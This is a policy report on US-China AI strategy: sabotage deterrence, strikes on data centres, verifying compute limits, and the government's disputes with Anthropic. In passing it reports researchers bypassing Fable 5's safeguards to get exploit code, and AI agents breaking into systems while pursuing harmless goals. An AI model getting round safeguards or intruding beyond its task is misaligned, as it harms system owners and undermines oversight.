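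Even a cyberattack could escalate to nuclear war. Wildeford and Delaney note that the American nuclear posture review of 2018 left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might rather risk American dominance than nuclear war, and the United States might dismiss a Chinese threat of sabotage as a bluff.

Mazarr says MAIM inverts the logic of the Cold War, when peace depended on the knowledge that a first strike would not benefit the attacker. MAIM would make first strikes part of the system. A state close to superintelligence would also have a reason to hurry, since success might protect it from further attack. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr fear that constant suspicion on both sides would produce "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

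The main reply is that the danger comes from superintelligence itself. Hendrycks and Khoja regard a bid for total dominance as the real act of aggression and sabotage as self-defence. They think opinion will change as officials understand the stakes, and point out that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. They also argue that agreed steps of escalation are safer than leaving each government to improvise in a panic. Without them, a state such as Russia might lose the ability to disrupt its rival's AI or steal its models, and could then choose outright war.

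Some governments would probably consider attacking a project they believed could end their independence. But deterrence also requires the victim to accept that the attack was limited and justified. If a foreign missile destroyed an American data centre, the US president would be unlikely to agree that the United States had started the conflict by training a model.

### Who would attack whom?

Most discussions of MAIM are about China attacking an American project to prevent an American monopoly. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) examined three scenarios for a preventive war and judged the absolute likelihood of war to be low in all three. They thought a state was more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival's. RAND's later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack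 in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same conclusion.

The nuclear cases fit this pattern. Israel almost certainly had nuclear weapons when it attacked the Iraqi and Syrian reactors, and neither Iraq nor Syria had any. A state with a monopoly has less to fear from retaliation, so C in the earlier formula is smaller. Weaker states sometimes attack a stronger rival before the gap widens, as Japan did in 1941, but Japan lost the war.

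The United States also considered attacking China's nuclear programme. In 1963 the Kennedy administration approached the Soviet Union about joint action, without success. In September 1964 President Johnson's advisers decided against an unprovoked attack, even though China could not have retaliated with nuclear weapons. China tested its first bomb a month later. The United States then lived with a Chinese bomb for decades, so the harm was smaller than some officials had feared.

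Supporters of MAIM can argue that a rival's monopoly on superintelligence would be very different from its first few bombs, because the losing state might not have decades to adjust. If so, what matters is whether leaders will believe this at the time. Import AI, a newsletter on AI research, concludes from the RAND analysis that telling policymakers how powerful AI could become might prepare them better, but might also make a preventive attack more likely.

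Some people in Washington are already thinking about such an attack. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) recommends that officials rehearse a possible American intervention against a Chinese AGI project, including its timing and methods. Its author, Jacob Stokes, writes that Washington should in some circumstances consider military strikes on Chinese data centres, even before China has AGI, while weighing the risk of a general war. He also argues that AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance, which weakens the case for striking early.

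### The strikes on Amazon's data centres

On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon Web Services data centres in the Gulf, two in the United Arab Emirates and one in Bahrain, according to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026). The United States and Israel had attacked Iran in February, and Iran was retaliating against American bases and civilian infrastructure across the region. X-Risk Daily's *Iran Strikes AWS Data Centres, Establishing Cloud Infrastructure as Legitimate Military Target* (2026) identifies the weapons as Shahed drones. Each costs tens of thousands of dollars, about as much as a top Nvidia GPU.

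The strikes support the claim that data centres are physically vulnerable. Data centres are large, cannot move, and stop working without power and cooling. Companies do not normally build them to withstand air attack. Iran also showed that a government at war may treat a foreign company's computers as a target. Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare* predicts that the largest new sites will become high-value strategic targets, and says new data centre hubs could change defence planning, particularly in the Indo-Pacific.

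Iran's strikes on data centres in two other countries are much weaker evidence that one nuclear power would attack another's AI project. Iran was already under attack, so it had less to lose by hitting back. Neither Iran nor the two countries it hit have nuclear weapons. Iran was also retaliating for a war rather than trying to prevent superintelligence. Striking a data centre in Tennessee during peacetime would be a very different decision for China, and it could not do so with short-range drones launched from its own territory.

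America's nuclear weapons did not stop Iran from damaging American property in another country. Attacking American data centres abroad may therefore be less likely to start a nuclear war than attacking those on American soil. Brookings argues that where to build frontier AI infrastructure has become a strategic choice. Doing more training in the Gulf would give American developers electricity and capital, but it would also give America's rivals targets that are less risky to attack.

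### How likely is MAIM to work?

Delaney has tried to put numbers on the forecast. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If so, he thinks China is 60 per cent likely to take action that delays American AI by at least six months. He then gives a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives

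0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.25

or about 25 per cent. If each estimate were ten percentage points higher, the result would be 39 per cent. If each were ten points lower, it would be 15 per cent.

The other 75 per cent includes some harmless outcomes. China might feel no threat because it was only slightly behind, or because its leaders correctly judged that nuclear deterrence would survive. The 75 per cent also includes cases in which China failed to notice the danger in time. Delaney notes that influential people in China are more likely than their American counterparts to doubt that today's kind of language model can lead to superintelligence.

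Delaney recognises that the estimates also affect one another. China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to fight, and the United States is less likely to race if it expects China to attack. If everyone believed the threat, it might work without any sabotage. MAIM would then be hard to observe, because a government that slowed down could say it did so because of its own safety concerns.

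In 2026 there is little sign that the threat of sabotage is deterring anyone from building superintelligence. American companies openly use AI to help build its successors. The published arguments for and against Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) do not cite a case in which one state sabotaged another's frontier AI project, though this is not strong evidence, since covert attacks might remain secret. But according to Mazarr, neither the US nor the Chinese government seems to expect a sudden and decisive defeat in AI.

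### Could the leading state reassure its rivals?

A rival is less likely to attack if it believes it would survive losing the race. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest consider how the United States could commit not to threaten other countries' survival, even if AI made such threats easy. They do not ask the United States to stop developing AI. The commitment would serve American interests by reducing the risk of a preventive war.

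The reassurance would not have to be complete. In the earlier example, a missile strike is worthwhile for China if it thinks American dominance is more than 40 per cent likely. Patell and Guest point out that an adversary may doubt whether AI could give any state a decisive strategic advantage, whether the United States would gain one, and whether it would use it to crush other countries. Suppose China puts each of these at 80 per cent, given the ones before it. The combined chance is

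0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 51 per cent

and the strike is worthwhile. If American diplomacy reduced only the last figure to 60 per cent, the combined chance would fall to about 38 per cent, and China would hold back.

But a promise made now may be hard to believe, for two reasons. The first is what Patell and Guest call the power shift problem. A state that breaks its word normally has to worry about how others will respond, but one with overwhelming power might not care. The second is that the people in charge, or their aims, may change. China's leaders could trust one American president and still worry about the next, or think that the prospect of dominance would tempt anyone.

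Spending money to show good faith does not necessarily solve this. If the United States were peaceful, it might spend $50 billion on a gesture of restraint to avoid war, but it might do the same if it were aggressive and wanted to avoid war only until it was strong enough to win. A better signal would cost the United States more if it later broke its promise. Patell and Guest discuss putting assets in escrow, which Washington would lose if it violated another country's sovereignty and recover if it kept its word. The deposit might have to be enormous to outweigh the gains from dominance.

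American developers could also write respect for other countries' sovereignty into their model specifications, the documents that set out how an AI should behave. An AI trained on such a document might refuse to help overthrow a foreign government. This would send a useful signal even if the rule were easy to remove. But developers could not offer a guarantee without a reliable way to make models obey the rule and pass it on to their successors, and they do not have one. China would also have to be confident that no secret model lacked the rule.

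An AI that refused to design weapons might still invent a material or sensor that engineers could later use in one. A rule strict enough to prevent this would also block a great deal of useful science. Making the rule permanent would be risky too, because developers need to be able to correct an AI that turns out to have the wrong goals.

Diplomacy is easier to start, though a rival has little reason to believe talk alone. Patell and Guest think regular meetings could show which assurances the other side believes and whether it is considering an attack. Washington could also emphasise uses of AI that would benefit both countries, such as curing diseases. President Trump has instead said that whoever wins AI wins, which a rival could reasonably take as a statement of intent.

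### Resilience or vulnerability?

Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. He would support the promise with better intelligence, continued investment to avoid falling far behind, and protection for AI infrastructure and society. Countries could spread out their data centres, strengthen their defences and prepare essential services to keep running after an attack. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also proposes deterring conflict by making the AI industry more resilient, drawing on how the superpowers' nuclear rivalry became more stable during the Cold War.

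Resilience is close to the opposite of MAIM. In the formula, it reduces p, the chance that an attack succeeds, so that attacking is no longer worthwhile. Hendrycks and Khoja want AI projects to remain vulnerable in order to discourage bids for dominance. A well-protected AI industry would be safer from a mistaken attack, but its rivals would have fewer ways to stop a reckless project short of war.

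The choice between resilience and sabotage depends largely on how superintelligence would arrive. Mazarr expects many small advances, faster in some fields than in others, and thinks turning discoveries into useful products will take years. No single moment would then justify an attack, and each country could adapt to the other's progress. If recursive self-improvement by AI instead gave one country an overwhelming lead within months, resilience at home might not protect its rivals from that country's new weapons, and they would have a stronger case for being able to disrupt the project.

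Anthropic's decision to delay training partly to improve security shows how the two approaches conflict. Mazarr would presumably welcome better protection against foreign attack. Delaney notes that anyone who prefers MAIM to an American race should not want companies to reach the highest of RAND's five security levels, because rivals need to see into a project and be able to disrupt it without missiles. An American government would find it difficult to justify such openness, because the weaknesses that would let China disrupt a dangerous project would also let China steal it, and could let in criminals with no interest in deterrence.

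## Can the two powers agree on limits and check that they are kept?

By early December 2026 the United States and China had agreed to hold regular talks on AI and to set up a channel for warning each other about incidents. Neither had accepted any limit on the models it may train. American officials have also described two wider understandings, on "minimum guardrails" and on human involvement in military decisions, but neither appears in China's published account of the same meeting.

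A limit on large training runs would go much further than any of this, and each side would want proof that the other was complying. Inspectors could get some of that proof by tracking chips, but several of the methods they would need are still immature.

### What both governments confirmed in September

Trump and Xi agreed at their Beijing summit in May to start talks on AI, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that the first round took place shortly before Xi's visit to Washington in September.

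The White House's fact sheet on that visit, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November, and a communication channel for SI incidents. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the dialogue covers much more than machines that surpass people. The White House said both leaders had agreed to use the term. China's list of results, published in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), confirms the dialogue and the channel in nearly the same words but calls the technology AI throughout.

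These are the firmest commitments so far because both governments published them, but they are only commitments to talk. As Stan (2026) pointed out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, the fact sheet does not define an incident. By mid-November there was still no public word on who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*.

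A working channel between the two governments could be valuable. Suppose an American company's AI agent breaks into a Chinese bank while pursuing some harmless goal, much as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Chinese investigators would see an attack coming from American servers. A quick warning from Washington might stop them from treating it as a state operation, but only if the company had noticed and reported the break-in and Beijing believed the explanation.

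Someone in Beijing would also have to answer a call. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that the two governments need a habit of talking before an emergency. The two armed forces may help build that habit, since they agreed in September to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

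Trump seemed to want little more than this. On the day of the summit he wrote of AI, "I want to leave it exactly where it is", and said that China felt the same (Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026)). Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, said that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as Stan reports. Before the summit, Campbell (2026), in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, thought a sweeping agreement to slow AI was unlikely but cooperation on the most dangerous risks was possible. The September texts fit that forecast, though they do not yet name any risks.

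### Two accounts of Shenzhen

The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after Washington announced new limits on China's access to chips. Bessent had said beforehand that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). After the meeting, Trump told NBC that he and Xi thought it would be good to have at least minimum guardrails for AI, but that they had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same day, he said he would not allow strong regulation of AI.

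China's official account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump* (2026), reports that Xi called for closer coordination against AI risks and for AI to remain under human control at all times, but it mentions no agreement on guardrails. "Minimum guardrails" is therefore Trump's description of a conversation, and neither government has published a rule that the other could accuse it of breaking.

The account of the military understanding also comes from only one side. Bessent described it to CNBC the next day, in an interview reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The second version is much weaker, because a general could order an offensive, leave every strike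 within it to machines, and still comply. Xi's remark about human control fits both versions, but Xinhua does not connect it with the armed forces.

Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the understanding would work. The 2024 agreement on nuclear weapons was narrower but clearer, because firing a nuclear weapon is a single, identifiable decision. In conventional war, a human might choose each target, approve a list of them, or release a swarm of drones that finds its own targets. An officer who approves 80 targets an hour has 45 seconds for each, and may do little more than accept the machine's selections.

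Outsiders would also struggle to check that the limits are kept. A drone that waits for a person's approval can look exactly like one that does not, and a software update can turn the first into the second. In *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, Ng (2026) expected the leaders to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. They could at least put the understanding in writing there.

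### Autonomous weapons at the United Nations

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at UN arms meetings in Geneva for more than a decade. Two days after the Shenzhen meeting, governments in Geneva agreed to start drafting international rules but left open whether the rules would be legally binding, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). The United States prefers a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. The talks work by consensus, so any major military power could block a text it disliked.

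Any agreement on limits will depend heavily on definitions. In 2022 China proposed a ban on "unacceptable" autonomous weapons. Its criteria included acting without human control for the whole mission and being impossible to stop once launched. Few commanders would want a weapon they could not stop, so such a ban would restrict China very little. A Pentagon directive of 2023 called for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, which does not require a person to approve each shot. Rules loose enough for both governments to accept might not change either one's plans. But even a non-binding definition of human control would help clarify what Trump and Xi are supposed to have agreed.

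### How inspectors could check a limit on training

Rules on weapons would not limit what models frontier developers could train. A treaty to restrain them would probably limit compute, since chips and data centres are easier to find than software. Suppose it capped the training of any one model at 3 × 10²⁷ calculations, about 50 times what the one-trillion-weight model described earlier needed. Inspectors would have to know where the chips were and what large groups of them were computing.

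| Method | What it can detect | What it misses | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Chips that leave a factory and never reach a declared site | Chips from before the registry or from secret factories | Makers use serial numbers, but there is no international registry |
| Satellite and power monitoring | Large buildings, cooling equipment, heavy electricity use | Small or disguised sites, and what any site is computing | Analysts already use it |
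| Location reports from chips | Chips that have moved to the wrong country | Old chips, and chips whose owners disable the reports | Early products |
| Usage reports from chips | Long training runs on many chips | Old chips, and chips that someone has tampered with | Mostly research |
| Inspections | False records and undeclared equipment at known sites | Sites that nobody has found | Long experience with nuclear sites, little with AI |
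| Whistleblowers | Secret projects and their purpose | Projects with loyal or frightened staff | Available now, but unpredictable |

A registry would have few places to start, because TSMC makes nearly all the best AI chips. Owners would report every sale, move and scrapping, and inspectors would check samples. If 1 per cent of a site's declared chips were missing, a random check of 300 serial numbers would expose the gap 95 per cent of the time:

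1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

Chips already in use would be hard to register, including an unknown number that smugglers have taken to China. The registry would also have to cover SMIC, which makes chips for Huawei, so China would need to open SMIC's factories to outsiders.

Satellites have already revealed a good deal about Huawei's Horinger site, but Epoch AI's high estimate of the site's compute is still about four times its low estimate, even though Huawei was not trying to hide the site. Electricity records would narrow the range. But a state that wanted to hide 100,000 H100s, which need about 140 megawatts, could put them beside an aluminium smelter that uses several times as much power.

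Timing a chip's replies can help to verify its location, because no signal travels faster than light. For example, a trusted server in Singapore could send the chip a puzzle that can be solved only with that chip's secret key, and time the reply. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the answer comes back within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away and cannot be in mainland China. A slow reply is inconclusive, since the network may be busy. In December 2025 Nvidia said that it had built location software of this kind, which customers could choose to install. A treaty would need something that owners could not switch off, and that would protect the key even from an engineer with a laboratory.

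Usage reports are harder to build. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a short fingerprint of the weights they are working on. The developer would tell inspectors how it had trained a model, and they would rerun small, randomly chosen parts of the training to check the results against the fingerprints. If the developer had hidden part of a run, some fingerprints would have no matching record. The inspectors could do the reruns on sealed computers in the developer's building, so they would not need to take the weights away.

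Inspectors on site could also check the wiring. Training needs very fast links between thousands of chips, while small groups of chips can serve users. A site licensed only to serve users could keep these groups physically separate, and inspectors could see whether anyone had connected them. But American and Chinese companies that fear theft of their model weights would not welcome inspectors from the other country.

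People are the least technical source of information. Suppose 500 people know about a secret training run. If each has a 1 per cent chance of exposing it in a given year, independently of the others, there is a 99 per cent chance that at least one will do so that year. If fear of prison reduces each person's chance to 0.1 per cent, the overall chance falls to 39 per cent. Exiles can also be sources, as in 2002, when an Iranian opposition group revealed the enrichment plant at Natanz.

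### How much would a hidden cluster matter?

No set of checks would find every chip, so negotiators would have to decide how much hidden compute they could tolerate. Suppose the largest declared cluster has a million H100-equivalents, a little less than Colossus 2, and each sustains 400 trillion calculations a second. It would reach the limit of 3 × 10²⁷ calculations in about three months. A secret cluster with a share s of its compute would need

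3 ÷ s months

to match that run. With a tenth of the compute, it would need 30 months.

A secret project could finish sooner by waiting for better training methods. If these methods make compute three times as productive each year, as assumed earlier in estimating China's lag, the project could wait 11 months and then train an equally good model in another 11. The last column shows the shortest total time, including any wait.

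| Hidden share | H100-equivalents | Months if training starts at once | Months with the best wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50,000 | 60 | 30 |
| 10% | 100,000 | 30 | 22 |
| 25% | 250,000 | 12 | 12 |
| 50% | 500,000 | 6 | 6 |

Which column matters depends on the purpose of the limit. If the aim is to stop either side from getting ahead, the longer times are the better guide, because developers who obeyed the treaty would also have improved their methods, and the cheat could get ahead of them only by using more compute than the treaty permits. If the aim is to keep anyone from building a model above a dangerous level of ability, the shorter times matter, and the limit would have to fall every year as methods improved.

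Slow cheating is also easier to catch. If spies, satellites and whistleblowers together have a 4 per cent chance of exposing the project each month, their chance of finding it is 59 per cent over 22 months but only 22 per cent over six. On these figures, inspectors could tolerate a few tens of thousands of missing chips but not half a million. The uncertainty about past smuggling is larger still, at more than a million H100-equivalents, although those chips are probably spread among many owners, who would have to pool them for a single training run.

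### Is counting chips a category error?

Dodge and Hochberg call the idea of verified limits on AI a "category error" because they see AI as a general industrial capability rather than a class of weapons. The competition is over chip time, model weights, engineers and electricity, and they say none of these is suited to inspections or ceilings. Claude, Anthropic's model, wrote most of the passage that makes this argument, and the two authors edited it.

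Dodge and Hochberg also think China would cheat. They argue that American courts and regulators would make American companies obey a treaty, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure its own members did not. China is behind in models and hardware, so a rule that slowed everyone would suit it. They would rather deny China chips, machines, cloud access and expertise, and expect those chokepoints to keep much of their value for five to ten years.

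Dodge and Hochberg's objection is strong against counting models, which are easy to copy, but weaker against counting chips. An AI chip is a physical object with a serial number, and a very large training run needs hundreds of thousands of them, along with a building and a great deal of power. Their own plan relies on this, since it includes controls on physical hardware, rented compute and even chips "already in the wild". A government that could enforce those controls could do much of what a treaty inspector has to do.

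They could answer that export controls and treaties must meet different standards. A control that stops 70 per cent of shipments still cuts a rival's supply by that much, but a treaty that misses 30 per cent of a rival's chips might leave enough for a secret project while the other side keeps to the limits. The smuggling cases they cite, such as the three men whom Singapore charged with fraud in 2025 over servers containing restricted Nvidia chips, show how much current enforcement lets through. But that enforcement operates without China's cooperation. Under a treaty, Chinese officials would themselves have to account for the chips, and a refusal would be informative.

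The complaint that a limit favours the weaker side is partly right. A cap on the size of training runs would let China catch up while American developers were held at the cap. But the cap would not restrict the compute used to run models, and the United States would still have perhaps seven to nine times as much of that as China. Whether Washington would accept that trade depends on how much it fears losing control of AI. Even if both governments wanted a moratorium, Roussel and colleagues note that a lack of ways to verify it could make it unworkable.

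### One nuclear success and one failure

Inspectors under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 were able to tell a legal product from a banned one. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to eliminate all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and by mid-1991 they had destroyed 2,692. American inspectors lived outside the gates of a missile factory at Votkinsk, in Russia. The factory was still allowed to make the SS-25, an intercontinental missile, but part of that missile closely resembled the banned SS-20, so the inspectors X-rayed the missile canisters as they left the factory.

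AI inspectors would face a harder version of this problem. A chip can switch from serving customers to training a banned model within minutes, so they would need to monitor how chips were used throughout their working lives. The treaty's inspections ended in 2001, and the United States withdrew in 2019 after accusing Russia of building a new missile that broke the rules.

North Korea's 1994 deal with the United States, the Agreed Framework, failed in a different way. North Korea froze its plutonium production at Yongbyon in return for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors. International inspectors monitored the site, and the freeze held for eight years, but North Korea was secretly working on uranium enrichment, another route to a bomb that is easier to hide. The deal collapsed after American officials confronted North Korea about this in 2002, and North Korea tested a nuclear weapon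 four years later. A treaty that covered only the largest data centres could fail in the same way if a developer found a way to build advanced AI with far fewer chips.

Finding a violation is also useless if nobody acts on it. Dodge and Hochberg point out that other governments knew Germany was breaking the Treaty of Versailles and did nothing effective to stop it. Under an AI treaty, the stronger side would at least have a quick remedy. If Washington discovered that China had been training on a hidden cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents for a year, the million-chip American cluster in the earlier example could match that training in about five weeks. China could not respond as quickly if the United States cheated. By Epoch AI's central estimate, the whole Horinger site has less computing power than 100,000 H100s, so Beijing would have reason to demand stricter inspections than Washington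 needed.

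## How do governments plan around AI that private companies build?

Governments negotiate agreements and draw up defence plans, but in the United States private companies own the frontier models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google sell them around the world, employ foreign researchers, and set their own rules for how customers use them. A company may forbid the military from doing something the law allows, and officials who want to keep a model away from foreigners may find that some of the people working on it are foreign. The US government had both problems with Anthropic in 2026.

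### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the history of the dispute. Anthropic's terms allowed the Pentagon to use Claude for offensive cyber operations and for analysing foreign intelligence, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. These limits were purely contractual. Anthropic could not directly see how the Pentagon used Claude or enforce the limits by technical means.

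In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. He said that if it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers that might expose military systems to spying or sabotage. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law, to make Anthropic provide Claude without restrictions. The second threat implied that the military needed a company that the first would label a security risk.

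Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with it. In early March the Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws.

The Pentagon's supporters say the dispute is about who decides how the country fights. The think tank AFPI, which filed the only outside brief for the government in the Washington appeal, argues that a supplier able to withhold or alter vital technology is a risk even if it does not intend sabotage. It wants officials who answer to the public to make these decisions. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that Judge Gregory Katsas said at a hearing in May that AI in three months would be "totally different from the AI of today". The Pentagon therefore had to trust Anthropic's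 next model as well as the one it was using.

Anthropic said that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be disastrous. It also said that the lawmakers who wrote existing law did not anticipate how much AI could reveal about ordinary Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The company argued that the government was punishing it for its public views on AI safety.

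On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its speech, had not given it a fair chance to respond first, and had misused the law behind one of the two designations. Government lawyers had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so their only remaining argument was that they could not trust the company. Lin found this hard to believe, because immediately after the blacklisting the Pentagon was pursuing a contract with Anthropic and telling it "we are very close here". She accepted that the Pentagon could choose any supplier it liked.

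Four weeks later, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation 2–1. Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to block work the department considered necessary (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). The majority also worried that an overly constrained model might shut down during an operation, and it rejected the retaliation claim (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). Judge Karen Henderson, who had called the designation "a spectacular overreach" in May, dissented.

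MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026) reports that the government had already argued that the two designations were distinct actions under different laws. That distinction allows both rulings to stand. One court saw retaliation and the other did not, apparently mainly because the judges differed over how far to defer to the Pentagon. Lin compared the officials' stated fears with their behaviour, whereas the appeals court had said in April that it would not lightly override the Pentagon's judgement during a war.

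For now, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it on defence work. Lin's ruling blocks the wider bans on other agencies using Claude and on contractors doing any business with Anthropic. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed it as ongoing in November.

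CCIA, a technology industry association that had supported Anthropic in court, warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the September ruling widens the meaning of "supply chain risk" and leaves contractors uncertain. Companies could respond by avoiding military work or by no longer asking for limits on it. The second seems more likely, since Hegseth told Anthropic that many other suppliers had never raised such concerns.

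### The order on Fable and Mythos

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against use in hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to trusted partners working on cyber defence. Three days later, the Commerce Department ordered the company to keep both models from all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and those on its own staff.

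Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its older models stayed available. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected to recalling a product "deployed to hundreds of millions of people" over one narrow weakness.

Researchers at Amazon triggered the order by reporting that they had found a way around Fable's safeguards. With the right prompts, the model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code that showed how to exploit one of them. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), eight other models could produce the same demonstration, including Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model beyond the reach of any American order. If Anthropic is right, most of what the order blocked was still available to foreign hackers elsewhere. But the company had an obvious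 interest in playing down the problem, and the Commerce Department's letter gave no details that would allow a comparison.

The department used an "is informed" letter, which lets BIS privately tell a single company that it needs a licence for a particular export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the letter's legal basis uncertain. One rule the letter cited concerns military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, yet the order covered nearly all foreigners. The letter also cited a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology.

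A more basic doubt is whether answering a user's question counts as exporting the model. Under American rules, giving a foreigner in the United States access to controlled technology can count as an export to that person's home country. Fable's users, however, see only its answers, never its weights or code, and BIS had long treated cloud computing as a service outside its controls. The government could reply that foreign companies can distil a model from its answers. But the rules do not count giving a foreigner a finished program as an export of this kind, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. Congress may settle part of the argument with the Remote Access Security Act, which has passed the House and, according to American Action Forum, would extend export controls to remote use of restricted technology.

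The law firm Greenberg Traurig described the order as the first known American export control on a particular frontier model. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the firm told clients to look for software that might call the two models automatically and to check which foreign employees could use it.

*Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports other reactions. Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser, could not understand why an administration willing to sell advanced chips to China would stop Britain from using American models. Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI industry, thought the order would push Chinese-born researchers to go home. The cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus was less sympathetic to Anthropic, saying it had described its product as a munition until a government believed it.

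The government restored access in two stages. On 26 June it let Anthropic give Mythos to more than 100 American companies and agencies, Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Four days later it lifted the controls on both models, and Fable returned on 1 July. By then Anthropic had trained a filter that it said blocked the Amazon technique in over 99 per cent of cases, although it also blocked harmless programming requests more often. The company promised the government earlier access to its most capable models, staff to help test them, and computing power for government research.

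The order therefore won the government a good deal of cooperation in under three weeks, whatever its legal merits. It also showed foreign customers that a letter from Washington could cut them off without warning. Anthropic agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wants a law with clear rules that apply to all frontier developers.

### What tools does a government have?

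The two cases involved contracts, licensing and a threat of compulsion. A government could also build frontier AI itself.

| Tool | What the government gains | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts | Models and support on agreed terms | The company can refuse the terms |
| Licensing | Power to stop a release or a foreign sale | It blocks use but does not supply a model |
| Compelled access | A model the owner does not want to provide | The company's staff may not cooperate |
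| State-run project | Control over the model and its uses | Enormous cost and a slow start |

Contracts work best when the government has several suppliers. If two companies each have an independent 10 per cent chance of becoming unavailable in a given year, the chance of losing both is 1 per cent. But the risks are not fully independent, because the leading developers all rely on chips from TSMC. Several companies could also refuse the same work if they share a policy on autonomous weapons.

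Licensing is faster and doesn't require the government to buy anything. Its main weakness is that it can harm the industry it is supposed to protect, because every interruption gives foreign customers a reason to choose an open-weight Chinese model that no government can switch off.

Hegseth did not carry out his threat to use the Defense Production Act, which lets the president put defence orders ahead of a company's other work. It is not clear that the government could use the act to make a company retrain a model or drop a limit on its use. Even if the government obtained a model's weights, it would still need the company's engineers to improve the model, and they could resign.

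A state-run project would avoid disputes with companies over terms, but the four largest American cloud companies planned to spend about 14 times as much in 2026 as the Pentagon has requested for AI computing infrastructure in 2027. A state project could hardly catch up without taking over a company's data centres and hiring its staff, many of whom could not easily get security clearances. Rivals might also see the project as a bid for dominance, which supporters of MAIM expect them to sabotage.

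### How China's position differs

China's leading AI developers are mostly private companies too, but the state has more ways to direct them. It requires companies to register chatbots and pass a security assessment before offering them to the public, and its 2017 intelligence law obliges organisations to assist intelligence work. The regulator also reportedly told technology companies to stop buying an Nvidia chip. Chinese courts answer to the Communist Party, so a company in Anthropic's position would be unlikely to win a ruling like Judge Lin's.

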